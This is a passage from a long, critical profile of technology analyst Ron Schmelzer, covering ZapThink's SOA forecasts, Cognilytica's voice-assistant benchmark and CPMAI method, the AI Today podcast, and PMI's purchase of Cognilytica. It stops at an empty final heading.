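# Ron Schmelzer's career: ZapThink, Cognilytica and the AI Today podcast

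## Who is Ron Schmelzer, and what was ZapThink?

Ron Schmelzer is an American technology analyst and entrepreneur. In 2000 he founded ZapThink, a small research firm that advised companies on how to connect their software. In 2017 he and Kathleen Walch founded Cognilytica, an AI research and training firm that the Project Management Institute bought in 2024. He has since started Scalebrate, a business for very small companies.

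### VirtuFlex and ChannelWave

Schmelzer's own profile on Wellfound, a recruiting site for start-ups, lists him as founder and chief executive of VirtuMall and VirtuFlex from 1994 to 1998. An independent source, a 1990s list of commercial software for the free operating system FreeBSD, includes VirtuFlex as a tool for building websites.

Accounts differ on how VirtuFlex became Schmelzer's next company, ChannelWave. Schmelzer writes that he hired a chief executive and that the business then merged with ChannelWave. Tech Monitor, reporting in 1999, described a single company that had started as Virtuflex Software Corp and began building private websites for IT companies in 1997. The firm's press releases also conflict, since ChannelWave (1999) gave its founding year as 1994 and ChannelWave (2001) gave it as 1997. This was probably one business that changed its product and name, and later used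 whichever founding date suited it.

By April 1999 Schmelzer was chief technology officer of ChannelWave, which sold "partner relationship management" software to a few large buyers. Manufacturers had traditionally dealt with their resellers and distributors by phone, fax, e-mail and meetings, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Cable & Wireless Catches a ChannelWave* (2001). ChannelWave moved that traffic to a website where a manufacturer could hand out sales leads and a reseller could work out a price quote. Tech Monitor reported an average price of $500,000, twelve working installations and expected sales of $4 million for 1999.

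According to Schmelzer's profile, ChannelWave raised $60 million in venture funding and was then sold to Click Commerce. The funding figure is roughly correct, since ChannelWave reported a total of $59 million in August 2001, but $26.5 million of that came in a round that closed about ten months after Schmelzer had started ZapThink.

The sale was smaller than the summary suggests. ChannelWave merged with an e-commerce firm, Aqueduct, in December 2003, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Aqueduct, ChannelWave Merge* (2003) reported. Click Commerce bought the partner-management side of the merged company in early 2005 for about $4.5 million, according to MHL News' *Click Commerce Acquires Optum*. That is less than a tenth of what ChannelWave had raised. The rest of the company was renamed Commerce5, and Digital River bought it that December for about $45 million, which included $12.6 million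 of liabilities according to socalTECH's *Digital River Acquires Commerce5* (2005). ChannelWave's investors presumably had a share in that second sale, but the business sold was online retailing, which seems to have come mostly from Aqueduct.

### What an industry analyst sells

An industry analyst studies a technology market and sells the findings to both buyers and sellers in it, as reports, advice or training. A bank about to spend several million dollars on software, for example, wants to know which products work. The software's maker wants to know what banks will buy next year, and would also welcome a respected outsider's good opinion. Gartner is the largest such firm. ZapThink was a very small one that depended on two people.

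Its subject was how to get programs to work together when different people wrote them at different times. For example, when a shop sells a $900 sofa on credit, its order system has to get a credit check from an outside agency, whose software runs on other machines and is written in another programming language.

XML is a standard text format for labelling data that both systems can read and write. If the order system sends `<amount>900</amount>`, the agency's program can identify 900 as a sum of money rather than a house number. The credit check is a web service, meaning that other programs can call it over the network. The order system sends an XML message to a known address and gets another one back with the answer.

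Service-oriented architecture, or SOA, means building all of a company's software this way. Credit checking, stock and delivery each become a separate service. When the shop opens a loan desk, the new loan program calls the existing credit check, so nobody has to write a second one. When the shop changes credit agencies, its programmers replace the code behind the address and leave the order system alone. This independence is called "loose coupling".

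In *SOA Implementation Best Practices*, Schmelzer (2007) insisted that SOA is "an architectural practice, not technology nor product", and that a company could have either SOA or web services without the other. This view suited ZapThink's business, because if companies can't buy SOA as a product, they need advice and training, which ZapThink sold.

### From XML to SOA

ZapThink dates its founding to October 2000, when it began producing a six-volume catalogue of more than 400 XML standards. The catalogue covered the work of over 300 organisations, and OASIS, the body behind the industry site XML.org, licensed parts of it. The company launched publicly on 27 June 2001. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Thinking about XML* (2001) carried the announcement, in which ZapThink described itself as the first research firm devoted entirely to XML and Schmelzer as its senior analyst and chief editor.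 He also sat on several of the committees then writing XML standards.

Jason Bloomberg, a former analyst at the larger research firm IDC, joined in 2001. According to a company profile at the IT History Society, he and Schmelzer had already written *XML and Web Services Unleashed*. The book came out in 2002, so presumably they finished writing it before he joined. ZapThink soon moved from XML and web services to SOA, according to the same profile. The second book, *Service Orient or Be Doomed!* (2006), was a business book about SOA.

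The firm's newsletter, ZapFlash, went to more than 20,000 subscribers, according to the profile. Schmelzer's January 2007 issue, *The SOA Forecast for 2007*, gives a fair idea of its style. In it, he graded his own predictions for 2006 and awarded himself "Four for Four!" on thin evidence. To support his prediction of a surge in SOA projects to meet government regulations, he said there were more of them than he could count on his fingers. He acknowledged that the predictions might have been too obvious.

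Two of his three predictions for 2007 concerned things that ZapThink was selling or would shortly help to sell. He expected a shortage of qualified architects, the people who design a company's systems as a whole. In the same passage he promoted two ZapThink remedies, a certification called the Licensed ZapThink Architect, which the firm had launched in late 2006, and a recruiting service, which Taft (2007) covered later that month in *ZapThink, Excel Partner Team to Zap SOA Skills Shortage*. Schmelzer also predicted that tools for testing SOA software would be the next hot market. In April, ZapThink announced a partnership with the software maker Mindreef, and Mackie (2007), in *SOA Report*, noted that quality assurance was one of its aims. The predictions may have been sincere and even correct. But the same newsletter quotes Warren Buffett's advice never to ask a barber whether you need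 a haircut, and Schmelzer applied it only to software vendors.

Bloomberg created the long-running certification course, according to his biography at the publisher O'Reilly, and more than 1,400 people had taken it by August 2011. In a profile of a later Schmelzer company, Technical.ly reported that his second business took no outside investment and reached millions of dollars in annual revenue within a few years. This must be ZapThink, though the revenue figure probably came from Schmelzer.

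In September 2007 the firm tried to grow by buying the Linthicum Group, an SOA consultancy. The purchase brought in David Linthicum, a well-known writer and speaker on SOA. In the press release from ZapThink (2007), Linthicum predicted that the combined firm would "instantly become the most influential SOA consulting organization in the world". But Rosenthal (2011), an SOA consultant who followed and admired the firm, recalled that Linthicum stopped contributing after a short time.

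### Vendors as customers

ZapThink openly sold to both vendors and their customers, and its 2007 press release lists "vendor, consulting, and end-user customers". The clearest example of vendor money is the November 2007 white paper in which Schmelzer defined SOA as a practice. IBM, then the largest seller of SOA software, commissioned the paper and hosts it on its own site. The second page discloses the commission in small print and describes the opinions as ZapThink's alone.

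The paper is better than an advertisement. Schmelzer compares four ways of connecting services, gives the weaknesses of each, and concludes that no single approach suits every company. He warns that some products are "old wine in new bottles". He does not recommend IBM in that comparison, but when he questions whether vendors' product lines are coherent, the companies he names are Oracle, BEA and Software AG, all IBM competitors. A reader who missed the small print would not know why that might matter.

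Vendors could also use research they had not commissioned, as ADTmag's *ZapThink examines Ascential SOA* shows. Schmelzer had written a report that forecast a huge market for SOA software and praised the data-integration company Ascential as well placed in it. The report led to an interview with an Ascential vice president. There is no sign that Ascential paid for the praise, but the forecasts are still worth checking, because predictions of fast growth help everyone who sells into the market and make the analyst's own subject look more important.

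### Three forecasts

The first dates from March 2002. InternetNews' *Market for XML Data Storage Technologies to Increase* (2002) reported that ZapThink put sales of technology for storing XML documents at $75 million in 2000 and predicted they would exceed $4.1 billion by 2005. To reach that figure, sales would have had to more than double every year on average.

Ordinary database companies that added XML features were forecast to take more than 65% of the money, or about $2.7 billion, and makers of specialised XML databases around $1.6 billion. Together these come to $4.3 billion, which is more than the stated total even without the content-management systems that the report also covered. The excess might come from rounding or from companies that fall in both groups.

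Nobody seems to have measured the same market in 2005 to check the dollar figure. Doing so would have been hard, because once a general-purpose database can store XML along with everything else, someone has to decide how much of its price to count as XML storage. Schmelzer correctly expected the big database companies to absorb most of the demand, which would be a problem for specialists.

ZapThink's forecast in the Ascential report was larger. It had the SOA market growing from $4.4 billion in 2005 to $43 billion in 2010, or about 58% a year. At that rate, the market would have reached about $27 billion in 2009. WinterGreen Research's *SOA Applications Middleware Market Shares and Forecasts Worldwide, 2010-2016* put SOA markets at $3.5 billion in 2009, which is below even ZapThink's figure for 2005. ZapThink's implied 2009 figure is nearly eight times as large. WinterGreen expected SOA markets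 to reach $8.2 billion by 2016.

Part of the gap is a matter of definition. ZapThink was counting what it called the "SOA implementation framework" market, and techpartner.news' *Service-oriented architecture benefits big players* lists the six existing markets that Bloomberg expected to merge into it:

- application security
- security appliances
- system management
- application integration
- data integration
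- business process management

WinterGreen counted application middleware, the software that passes data between programs, including some business process management. That is narrower than Bloomberg's six categories, on which companies might well have spent tens of billions of dollars in 2010. Such a total would prove little, because companies were already buying security products and management tools before anyone talked about SOA. The forecast was interesting because it implied that these purchases would turn into one market, organised around SOA. WinterGreen's numbers don't support that, and they make $43 billion look far too high for anything a buyer in 2010 would have recognised as SOA software. WinterGreen was selling market research too, so its estimate isn't neutral, but its bias would presumably be towards a bigger market.

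The third forecast is the easiest to test. In September 2003 Schmelzer told Seeley (2003), in *Web services pressuring middleware makers*, that integration middleware would "quite likely" disappear as a separate product market by 2007. His reasoning was sensible. Companies had been buying special software to translate between their programs. If BEA, IBM and Microsoft built that ability into their basic platforms, and new applications included web services, there would be much less to translate. Middleware makers would then have to cut prices or move on to more ambitious products, such as software for managing whole business processes. He said Tibco, for example, was already trying to reposition itself.

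Middleware remained in use. Schmelzer's own white paper of November 2007 describes a central integration server, with an adapter for each program, as a "common" way of building SOA. In 2009 Anne Thomas Manes, an analyst at the research firm Burton Group, complained that most companies were still connecting their systems as they always had, with middleware she called slow and inefficient. After that, WinterGreen still measured middleware as a market and ranked Tibco among the leaders.

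The forecast was more accurate about the market's direction than about its timing. By late 2007, Software AG had acquired the integration company webMethods, Oracle was trying to buy BEA, and large vendors were offering "one stop shopping" for SOA, in the white paper's phrase. Tibco was selling business process software, as Schmelzer had said companies like it would have to.

### "SOA is dead"

Manes made her complaint about middleware while defending a blog post that had annoyed much of the industry. The post, published on 5 January 2009, was a mock obituary for SOA that gave 1 January as the date of death and the recession as the cause. Taft (2009) quoted it at length in *SOA* two days later. She wrote that companies had spent millions and, with rare exceptions, had neither cut their costs nor become quicker to change. Many were worse off, in her view, with slower projects and more fragile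 systems. Budget holders had lost patience, and "SOA" had become a bad word that architects should stop using. She thought they should keep building services, which she told Taft mattered more than ever.

In an interview that March with Waters (2009), *A SOA Post Mortem with Anne Thomas Manes*, Manes cited research to support her view. She and her colleagues had spent much of 2008 asking companies how their SOA efforts were going. She could name three successes: Bechtel, British Telecom and MassMutual. She credited even these to a wider overhaul of the IT department that included SOA. She worried that architects who took a large SOA proposal into a 2009 budget meeting would "get cut down".

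Schmelzer replied in an interview for the same Taft article, within two days of the post and before Manes had explained herself at length. He called it "misguided" to declare SOA dead "either as a term or as a concept". He argued that commentators had simply grown bored with it and that Manes was in an echo chamber that had stopped echoing. He pointed to a surge in SOA training and consulting over the previous year.

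That last point is weaker than it sounds. ZapThink sold training and consulting, so Schmelzer had a good view of demand for them but also a stake in it. Companies can also train staff for projects that later fail, so high demand for training is consistent with everything Manes found. Schmelzer nearly conceded her main finding. He told Taft that if someone showed him a company that had truly mastered cheap and constant change, he would call that SOA success, and he said of the others, "All the rest are on that path."

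Schmelzer and Manes agreed that services were worth building and that hardly anyone had yet got the promised benefits. They disagreed about whether to keep seeking funding under the name "SOA". Schmelzer's partner, Bloomberg, was closer to Manes on this. He commented that businesses had never wanted "SOA", that the label had become a bad word, and that one of the best practices of SOA was not to call it that.

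Events best supported Bloomberg's view. In October 2011, Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for SOA Governance Technologies* (Malinverno and Plummer, 2011) described SOA as an approach that "becomes mainstream and takes on different names". Schmelzer was right that the idea would survive, and Manes had a point about the term.

### The sale to Dovèl

By then Dovèl Technologies, a contractor whose clients included the Food and Drug Administration and the Defense Department, had bought ZapThink. It announced the purchase on 15 August 2011. The price is not public, according to Washington Technology's *Dovèl Technologies acquires SOA, cloud computing training firm* (2011). Bloomberg stayed on as president of the new subsidiary, which kept the newsletter and the architect course.

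Rosenthal, writing the next month, saw the sale as typical of what happens to small analyst firms. Once a technology matures, as SOA had, it needs people to install it instead of evangelists. The next subject was cloud computing, but a firm whose one or two experts are fully booked on SOA has no time to get in early, and by the time demand shifts, others have taken the lead. A firm of Gartner's size can assign different analysts to each subject. The argument fits ZapThink reasonably well, although the firm had already moved from XML to SOA and by 2011 was also teaching cloud computing.

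Schmelzer planned to work for ZapThink as a consultant for a few months, helping to hand over customers and content, and then leave. He already had another company to go to. In April 2010 he and Jim Hagen had founded Bizelo, a Baltimore company that made software for small businesses. At the time of the sale, he told the local business press that small companies would dominate the years ahead.

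## What did Cognilytica and the AI Today podcast do?

Bizelo sold small, single-purpose apps, for jobs such as tracking stock or handling returns, at about $30 a month each. In 2012 Schmelzer hoped to have 34 of them by the end of the year and to crowdfund $750,000, according to Technical.ly's *Bizelo*. By the next summer there were "just a handful", and in Technical.ly's *TechBreakfast expands to Silicon Valley, Austin, NYC and Boston* he called online retail "not a very good market", because large shops wrote their own software and hobbyists wouldn't pay for any. His side project, TechBreakfast, was doing better. It was a free monthly event where start-ups and others demonstrated their products. It had begun with a dozen people around a table, and fees from sponsors, including Technical.ly, now brought in nearly as much as Bizelo did. Kathleen Walch, who had a background in direct marketing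 and data, started working with him there in about 2014. She said in an interview on Podchaser that she came to TechBreakfast through people she had met while running a start-up that failed, presumably HourlyBee, a scheduling service for home repairs and similar jobs.

### A second analyst firm

Schmelzer and Walch wrote in PMI's *Preparing Project Managers for an AI-Driven Future* (2024) that AI began to appear in nearly every start-up's demonstration around 2016, mostly as voice technology like that in Siri and Google Home. In 2017 they founded Cognilytica to cover the new market. Walch called it a "boutique analyst firm" in Pondering AI's *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch*. Much like ZapThink, it started with a fashionable subject and very few people.

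They soon decided that companies had no method for running AI projects, so they wrote one, called Cognitive Project Management for AI (CPMAI), and sold training and a certificate in it. Schmelzer dated the method to about 2017 in Cora Systems' *Emerging Trends in AI* (2022) and to 2018 when he spoke to Pondering AI. His profile on The Org, a site that publishes company org charts, lists a 2018 certificate in AI project management from his own firm. Cognilytica took about a year to launch a certification, compared with six years at ZapThink. Cognilytica also continued to publish research, and its test of voice assistants received some early press coverage.

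### Testing voice assistants

Cognilytica released the test on 31 July 2018, according to its podcast, AI Today. The test covered Amazon's Alexa, Google Home, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. The founders explained their method in a 2019 conference talk, which the trade magazine Speech Technology published in parts. The first part, *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 1*, describes ten categories of ten questions, plus ten calibration questions that either all the assistants or none of them should get right. A synthetic voice asked the questions because some of the firm's interns were not native English speakers.

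The founders graded each answer from 0 to 3. An assistant got 0 for saying it couldn't help, 1 for a wrong answer, 2 for a long ramble in which the user might find the right answer, and 3 for a correct one. Many questions needed common sense more than facts. One asked whether to put a wool sweater in the dryer. In another, Paul tried to phone George "but he wasn't successful", and the assistant had to work out who "he" was.

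TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized* gives the share of adequate answers in the first two years. TechTarget also published articles by both founders, so its coverage is not very independent.

| Assistant | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | 25% | 34.7% |
| Google | 23% | 34.0% |
| Cortana | 12% | 31.9% |
| Siri | 11% | 24.3% |

TechTarget called the improvement dramatic, but Cognilytica had changed the questions between the tests in the two columns, and some of the rise might come from easier ones. TechTarget described the 2019 version as 120 questions in 12 categories. That can't be right either, because 34.7% of 120 is 41.6, which isn't a whole number of questions. All four scores fit a total of 144, which would be 12 questions in each category.

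The founders wanted to test reasoning without also testing speech recognition, but they didn't entirely succeed. When the synthetic voice asked Cortana for 10 + 10, Cortana described a climate charity called 10:10. It got the sum right when a different voice asked. The synthetic voice came from Polly, a speech service from Amazon, which also made the winning assistant. Schmelzer said Cortana failed with half of Polly's voices, and he blamed the way Microsoft had trained its speech recognition. The founders had filmed every question and put the results online, which helped when Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the error.

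They had also picked questions that the assistants were likely to fail. In Speech Technology's *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 8*, Schmelzer says they were "counting on a significant amount of failure" because they wanted to find the limits of the machines' intelligence. Other testers got very different results. The investment firm Deepwater put 800 questions to the same four assistants, and their scores ran from 52% for Cortana to 86% for Google. Siri came second in that test, with 79%, but last in both of Cognilytica's. For *Voice Assistants Cannot Answer All Your Questions*, the research firm Forrester asked 180 commercial questions, such as which waterproof mascara is best, and got answers to 35% of them. Cognilytica's test was decent evidence that the assistants of 2018 could barely reason, but it was a poor guide to which one to buy.

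### Data preparation and labelling

Another Cognilytica report covered preparing data for machine learning. For example, a program that learns to recognise cats usually needs thousands of pictures that a person has already marked "cat" or "not cat". Someone also has to remove duplicates, fix errors and put dates into one format. Cognilytica estimated that such work takes over 80% of the time companies spend on AI projects, according to TechTarget's *Data preparation for machine learning still requires humans*.

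TechTarget mentions no survey or sample behind the 80% figure. It supports the figure by saying that preparing data involves far more steps than building and deploying a model, but the number of steps doesn't show how many hours they take. Data preparation may well take most of the time, but the 80% is best read as an analyst's estimate.

The report also had market forecasts, like those ZapThink used to make. Cognilytica put spending on outside labelling companies at $150 million in 2018 and expected it to exceed $1 billion by 2023, or growth of about 46% a year. It expected spending on in-house labelling to rise from $750 million to over $2 billion in the same period. The in-house figures seem hard to check, since few companies separately record the hours their staff spend labelling pictures.

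Cognilytica's research was useful to vendors, as ZapThink's had been. TechTarget lists CloudFactory among the new labelling companies. In July 2019 the data science site KDnuggets listed a report on buying such services, *High-Quality AI And Machine Learning Data Labeling At Scale* (2019). The listing was tagged with CloudFactory's name and opened with Cognilytica's estimate, but gave it as "as much as 80%" instead of "over 80%", changing it from a minimum to a maximum. The estimate also suited Cognilytica because it supported the main message of the method the firm was teaching, that AI projects are data projects.

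### The seven patterns of AI

Walch says that people kept getting stuck on what counts as AI, so in 2018 or 2019 she and Schmelzer started asking what a given system is for. They came up with seven answers, which Cognilytica says it found by analysing hundreds of uses of AI. The table follows the definitions in *Understanding the Seven Patterns of AI* (Walch and Schmelzer, 2024).

| Pattern | What the system does | Example |
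| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperpersonalization | Builds a changing profile of each person | Individual fitness plans |
| Conversation and human interaction | Deals with people in language, images or sound | Chatbots, translation |
| Recognition | Identifies things in images, sound or text | Reading handwriting |
| Patterns and anomalies | Learns what is normal and flags what isn't | Fraud detection |
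| Predictive analytics | Forecasts, and leaves the decision to a person | Predicting equipment failures |
| Goal-driven systems | Learns by trial, error and reward | Game-playing programs |
| Autonomous systems | Acts with little human help | Self-driving vehicles |

The seven patterns give managers a practical checklist. A shop that wants "an AI chatbot" to recommend products may find that it needs both a conversational system and a profile of every customer, which require different data. The patterns are less precise as a theory of AI, because six describe a purpose while "goal-driven" mostly describes a way of training. The 2024 version also stretches the conversational pattern to include programs that generate video. Cognilytica doesn't seem to have published the list of cases or the rules it used to sort them, so nobody else can check whether another analyst would also arrive at seven.

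### How CPMAI works

CPMAI grew out of an older method, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM). Data mining means searching large sets of records for useful patterns. *Data Science Methodologies* (2021), a scholarly review, credits the software companies SPSS and Teradata with developing CRISP-DM in 1996 and lists its six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. CPMAI has the same six phases in the same order but calls the last one "operationalization".

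The founders have been open about this. Schmelzer told Pondering AI that they "had to resurrect an old methodology". According to TechTarget's *Cognilytica expands on CRISP DM model for AI project management*, the methodology also draws on a data science process that Microsoft introduced in 2016, the firm's own research, and Agile, a family of methods in which programmers work in short rounds and change the plan as they learn. Cognilytica added advice on training and testing models. The current version also has checks for bias and legal compliance, and a last phase that continues after launch.

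A made-up example shows what a team decides in each phase. A retailer ships 10,000 orders a week, and 800 arrive late. Each late order costs it $20 in refunds and phone calls, or $16,000 a week. Someone proposes a model to predict which orders will be late.

In phase one, business understanding, the retailer asks whether the prediction would be worth anything. It might be, because with a day's warning the retailer can move an order to a faster courier for $5. Managers set a target of $2,500 a week in net savings. They also look for a simpler fix. If nearly all the late orders come from one warehouse, they should fix the problem there instead of building a model. In *PMI-CPMAI™*, the fullest public outline of the method, Walch and Schmelzer (2025) tell teams to pause at this point if they can't define the business value.

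In phase two, data understanding, the team finds out which records exist and whether to trust them. It needs past orders that show both the promised date and the arrival date. Perhaps one courier records only when a parcel left the depot. Without true arrival dates for a good share of orders, the team can't train the model, and the project should stop until the courier can supply them. The founders have a test for this stage, the "AI Go/No-Go", which Schmelzer described to Cora Systems as nine traffic lights that must all be green before work continues.

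Phase three is data preparation. The team joins the warehouse's records to the couriers', deletes duplicates and labels each past order "late" or "on time". It has to leave out anything the retailer would learn only after dispatch, such as a customer's complaint, or the model will do well in testing but fail in practice. If too few orders remain after cleaning, the team goes back to phase two.

In phase four, model development, the team chooses an algorithm, trains it on, say, last year's orders and tests it on orders not used in training. If after several rounds the model does no better than a simple rule such as "rural orders in December run late", the retailer should use the rule.

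Phase five, evaluation, compares the model's results with the target from phase one. Suppose the model flags 1,000 orders a week and 400 of them really would have been late. Upgrading all 1,000 costs $5,000. If every upgrade works, the retailer avoids $8,000 of losses, so it gains $3,000 a week and the project passes. But the model is right only 90% of the time, because it wrongly flags 600 orders and misses 400 late ones. A program that always predicted "on time" would be right 92% of the time and save nothing, which is why the business target has to come first. The team should also check whether the model keeps favouring some neighbourhoods over others for upgrades.

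In phase six, operationalization, the retailer connects the model to its warehouse system and monitors it, because couriers and customers' habits change. Once fewer than a quarter of the flagged orders would have been late without an upgrade, each $5 upgrade costs more than it saves on average, and the retailer should retrain the model or switch it off. To detect this, it has to keep sending a few flagged orders by the slow courier, because an upgraded parcel that arrives on time doesn't show whether it would otherwise have been late.

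Teams can return to earlier phases at any point. The founders told The Digital Project Manager that CPMAI is more of a step-by-step process than a project management methodology, and that seems right. Most of its value is in making people ask the questions that are quick to answer before they pay for the expensive work.

### Does it raise success rates?

Schmelzer and Walch say CPMAI helps AI projects succeed, and so does PMI, which now sells it. PMI (2024) tells readers the approach can "significantly increase their chances of AI project success", but gives no figures comparing projects that used CPMAI with projects that didn't. PMI's announcement of the sale, *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), supports the claim by saying that the method draws on "hundreds of real-world AI projects". PMI also prints testimonials. In its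 *Lead successful AI transformation projects*, a consultant says the certification gave him "deeper clarity on how AI projects actually work", which praises the course but doesn't show whether his projects went better.

The other claims are about adoption. Schmelzer told Cora Systems in 2022 that thousands of people used CPMAI, along with organisations such as Coca-Cola and Rio Tinto. PMI's *How to Avoid AI Project Failure* refers to Fortune 1000 firms and government agencies. Even if these claims are accurate, they don't show that CPMAI works, because companies adopt plenty of methods that don't. Companies that pay for this training are probably also more careful than average, so they might have done better than average even without it.

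No independent study of CPMAI's results seems to exist, but independent research supports its founders' diagnosis. *Data Science Methodologies* criticises CRISP-DM for usually producing a fixed plan that hardly allows for the uncertainty of exploratory work, a weakness that CPMAI's repeated rounds are meant to fix. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) cites a finding that 82% of data science teams follow no process model, and tries a similar fix in a real organisation by combining CRISP-DM with Extreme Programming, an Agile method. Finding out whether CPMAI works better than CRISP-DM used with common sense would require a comparison of similar projects and a definition of failure. Schmelzer often says that 80% of AI projects fail, but it's hard to say what an improvement would look like without knowing what he counts as failure.

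### Government audiences

Cognilytica was based in Washington, D.C., and federal agencies were an obvious market. Walch helped to start an AI working group at ATARC, a non-profit that brings government technology staff together with companies, and chairs it, according to her biography in TechTarget's *Kathleen Walch*. Schmelzer's biography, in Cognitive World's *Ron Schmelzer*, also calls him ATARC's AI chair, so they may have shared the job or held it in turn. The working group was a kind of public service, but it also brought Walch and Schmelzer, who sold AI training, into contact with officials who might buy it. In 2019 the pair presented CPMAI at AI World Government, a conference in Washington. GovForum's *AI, Project Management & GovCon* later claimed that government proposals recognise the method, but did not name any such proposals.

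### AI Today

The founders started the weekly AI Today podcast along with the firm in 2017, partly to find out for themselves what companies were doing with AI. Schmelzer told Cora Systems that other shows covered research, the distant future or ethics, while theirs covered what listeners could do now.

Well-known early guests included James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and Colin Angle, a founder of the robot maker iRobot. Most of the interviews the hosts talk about were with people using AI inside large organisations, such as the Scottish government's chief data officer. Episodes listed around *How AI and Project Management Fit Together* include a guest from the drinks company Diageo on hyperpersonalization and another guest on applying CPMAI. Walch said listeners often wrote in to say that a guest from another industry had exactly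 their problem.

Between interviews, the hosts ran teaching series. One in 2019 covered the seven patterns one at a time. AI Today's *Patterns of AI* (2019), episode 112, covered autonomous systems. A series on failed projects was among the most popular, according to Walch. It used cases from the news, including Walmart's cancelled shelf-scanning robots and the Uber self-driving car that killed someone. In 2022 the hosts began a long glossary, with a short episode for each term or group of terms. For example, AI Today's *Seven Patterns of AI* (2022), episode 289, came out that December and lasted 11 minutes. The glossary was useful to beginners and also served as a free sample of the paid course.

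Soon after the 2024 sale, Schmelzer said AI Today had 470 episodes, which means the pace had risen to nearly two a week. He also told Pondering AI that it was one of the top three AI podcasts, with "well over 100,000 monthly downloads". Two years earlier he had said "tens of thousands" and admitted he didn't know the current count. Both download figures are his own, and neither is a number of listeners. Spread evenly over 470 episodes, 100,000 downloads a month would be only about 210 each, though new episodes presumably got far more than old ones. The only outside evidence is a rating of 4.4 out of 5 from 155 people on Apple's podcast service. Few listeners rate podcasts, so this doesn't contradict Schmelzer, but it does little to support a place in the top three.

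On 19 September 2024, the hosts announced in the AI Today episode *Cognilytica is now part of PMI!* (2024) that they had sold the firm.

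## What changed when the Project Management Institute bought Cognilytica?

PMI was a far larger organisation than Cognilytica. It is a not-for-profit membership association that dates from 1969, according to the World Economic Forum's *Project Management Institute (PMI)*. It publishes standards for project managers, and trains and certifies them. PMI's chief executive, Pierre Le Manh, told Khelifi (2026), in *Together, let us maximize project success and truly elevate our world!*, that it had about 1.85 million active certificate holders and more than 763,500 members.

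### Why PMI wanted an AI training firm

PMI has long depended on one certificate, the Project Management Professional (PMP), which requires at least three years' experience of leading projects. In *Certification Statistics by Month and Year*, a member of PMI's online forum (Anonymous, 2026) copied figures that PMI's magazine had printed in September 2017. There were 791,448 PMPs and fewer than 61,000 holders of the seven other certificates combined, so the PMP made up about 93% of the total.

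Le Manh told Khelifi that PMI had picked eight subjects it expects to shape project work, including AI, sustainability and change management. It wants research, courses, certificates and a community for each. PMI is building some of this itself and buying the rest. Besides Cognilytica, it has acquired the Agile Alliance and two other groups, and it holds a majority stake in a joint venture on "green" project management.

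PMI had started its own AI programme in 2023 and already had PMI Infinity, an AI assistant for project managers. Cognilytica brought a finished certificate, a course to go with it and a podcast to advertise both.

Cognilytica matched PMI members' needs less closely than PMI suggested. PMI's press release about the purchase cited a survey of 500 project professionals, in which roughly two in five used generative AI in more than half of their project work. PMI took this as a sign that its members needed AI training. But CPMAI is for managers who run projects to build AI systems, and they need different skills from managers who use ChatGPT to write up a meeting. Two months later, Walch told PMI that about 95% of conversations about AI concerned tools that help people do their own jobs, which would put most of the interest outside Cognilytica's main product.

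The founders' reasons for selling are easier to follow. Schmelzer said in the same interview that many people working towards CPMAI already had a PMP, and that some of them had suggested closer ties with PMI. He wanted to reach more project managers. Walch also wanted PMI's "respect and legitimacy", which makes sense for a firm that sold certificates. A certificate is worth little if employers don't recognise the name on it, and many more employers know PMI than knew Cognilytica.

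### The terms

PMI announced the purchase at its annual conference in Los Angeles. It said it would add Cognilytica's certificates and courses, chiefly CPMAI, to its own. PMI members would get access to thousands of pieces of Cognilytica's content, including AI Today, and PMI Infinity would also draw on the firm's expertise. Both founders joined PMI's senior leadership team, according to AI Today.

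PMI did not disclose the price, and it doesn't seem to have become public since, so outsiders can't tell how well the founders did from the sale.

Schmelzer became general manager of PMI Cognilytica, as PMI now called the business. He was also "Global Head, Director of AI Partnerships & Outreach", according to Cognitive World's page on The Org. Walch became PMI's director of AI engagement and community.

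### From CPMAI to PMI-CPMAI

PMI sold the certificate under its old name for a year. On 30 September 2025, it replaced version 7 of CPMAI with the PMI Certified Professional in Managing AI, or PMI-CPMAI. The letters in the certificate's name no longer stand for Cognitive Project Management for AI, but the method behind it is still called CPMAI and still has its six phases. PMI said it had redesigned the certification to the same standards as the PMP and added a framework for trustworthy AI to the course.

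PMI advertises the certificate with the words "No experience required". Candidates must complete PMI's preparation course before they can book the exam, according to Intellectual Point, a company that sells training for it. The course is self-paced, takes 21 hours, and has an introductory module followed by one for each phase. The exam has 120 questions and lasts 160 minutes. To keep the certificate, holders must log 30 hours of learning, teaching or similar work every three years. PMI offers the course and exam in ten languages.

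The certificate's official badge lists its level as "Foundational", which seems more accurate than PMI's description of it as the "gold standard" in AI project management. Someone who has never managed a project could finish the course in a week and sit the exam. An employer can reasonably take the certificate as evidence that the holder knows the method, but not that they have used it.

In June 2026 PMI (2026) announced that the certificate had become "Awardable" on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, which the US Department of War runs to speed up purchases of AI products and training. The marketplace saves time by giving agencies a library of vendors' pitch videos that have already passed a competitive assessment. Awardable status doesn't mean that any agency has bought the training, and PMI named no buyers.

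### How many people hold it?

PMI doesn't seem to have published the number of PMI-CPMAI holders. Le Manh told Khelifi in February 2026 that PMI-CPMAI was PMI's fastest-growing certification. That may well be true, but new certifications start from a low base, so one can grow quickly and still be small. Going from 1,000 holders to 2,000 would be growth of 100%. PMI's certifications as a whole grew by 7% in a year, or about 120,000 holders.

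Le Manh also said that more than a million learners had registered for PMI's digital courses on AI. That figure covers all of PMI's AI courses, and PMI offers an introduction to CPMAI for free, so the figure doesn't show how many people paid for the exam and passed.

PMI used to publish the number of holders of each certificate. When the anonymous forum member asked for up-to-date figures in April 2026, a PMI employee replied with a link to the latest quarterly statistics. Another member, Rami Kaibni, then asked whether PMI had stopped breaking the figures down by certificate, and got no answer in the thread. Kaibni told Alaa, who had asked a similar question on the forum, that searching PMI's public registry by country and certificate, with the name left blank, gives a total. Someone could presumably count PMI-CPMAI holders by adding up the totals for each country.

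The total may not be large. PMI's certificate in scheduling, a skill that nearly every project needs, had 1,718 holders in 2017. PMI-CPMAI probably has more holders, because AI is a far more fashionable subject and the certification is open to beginners.

### When Schmelzer left

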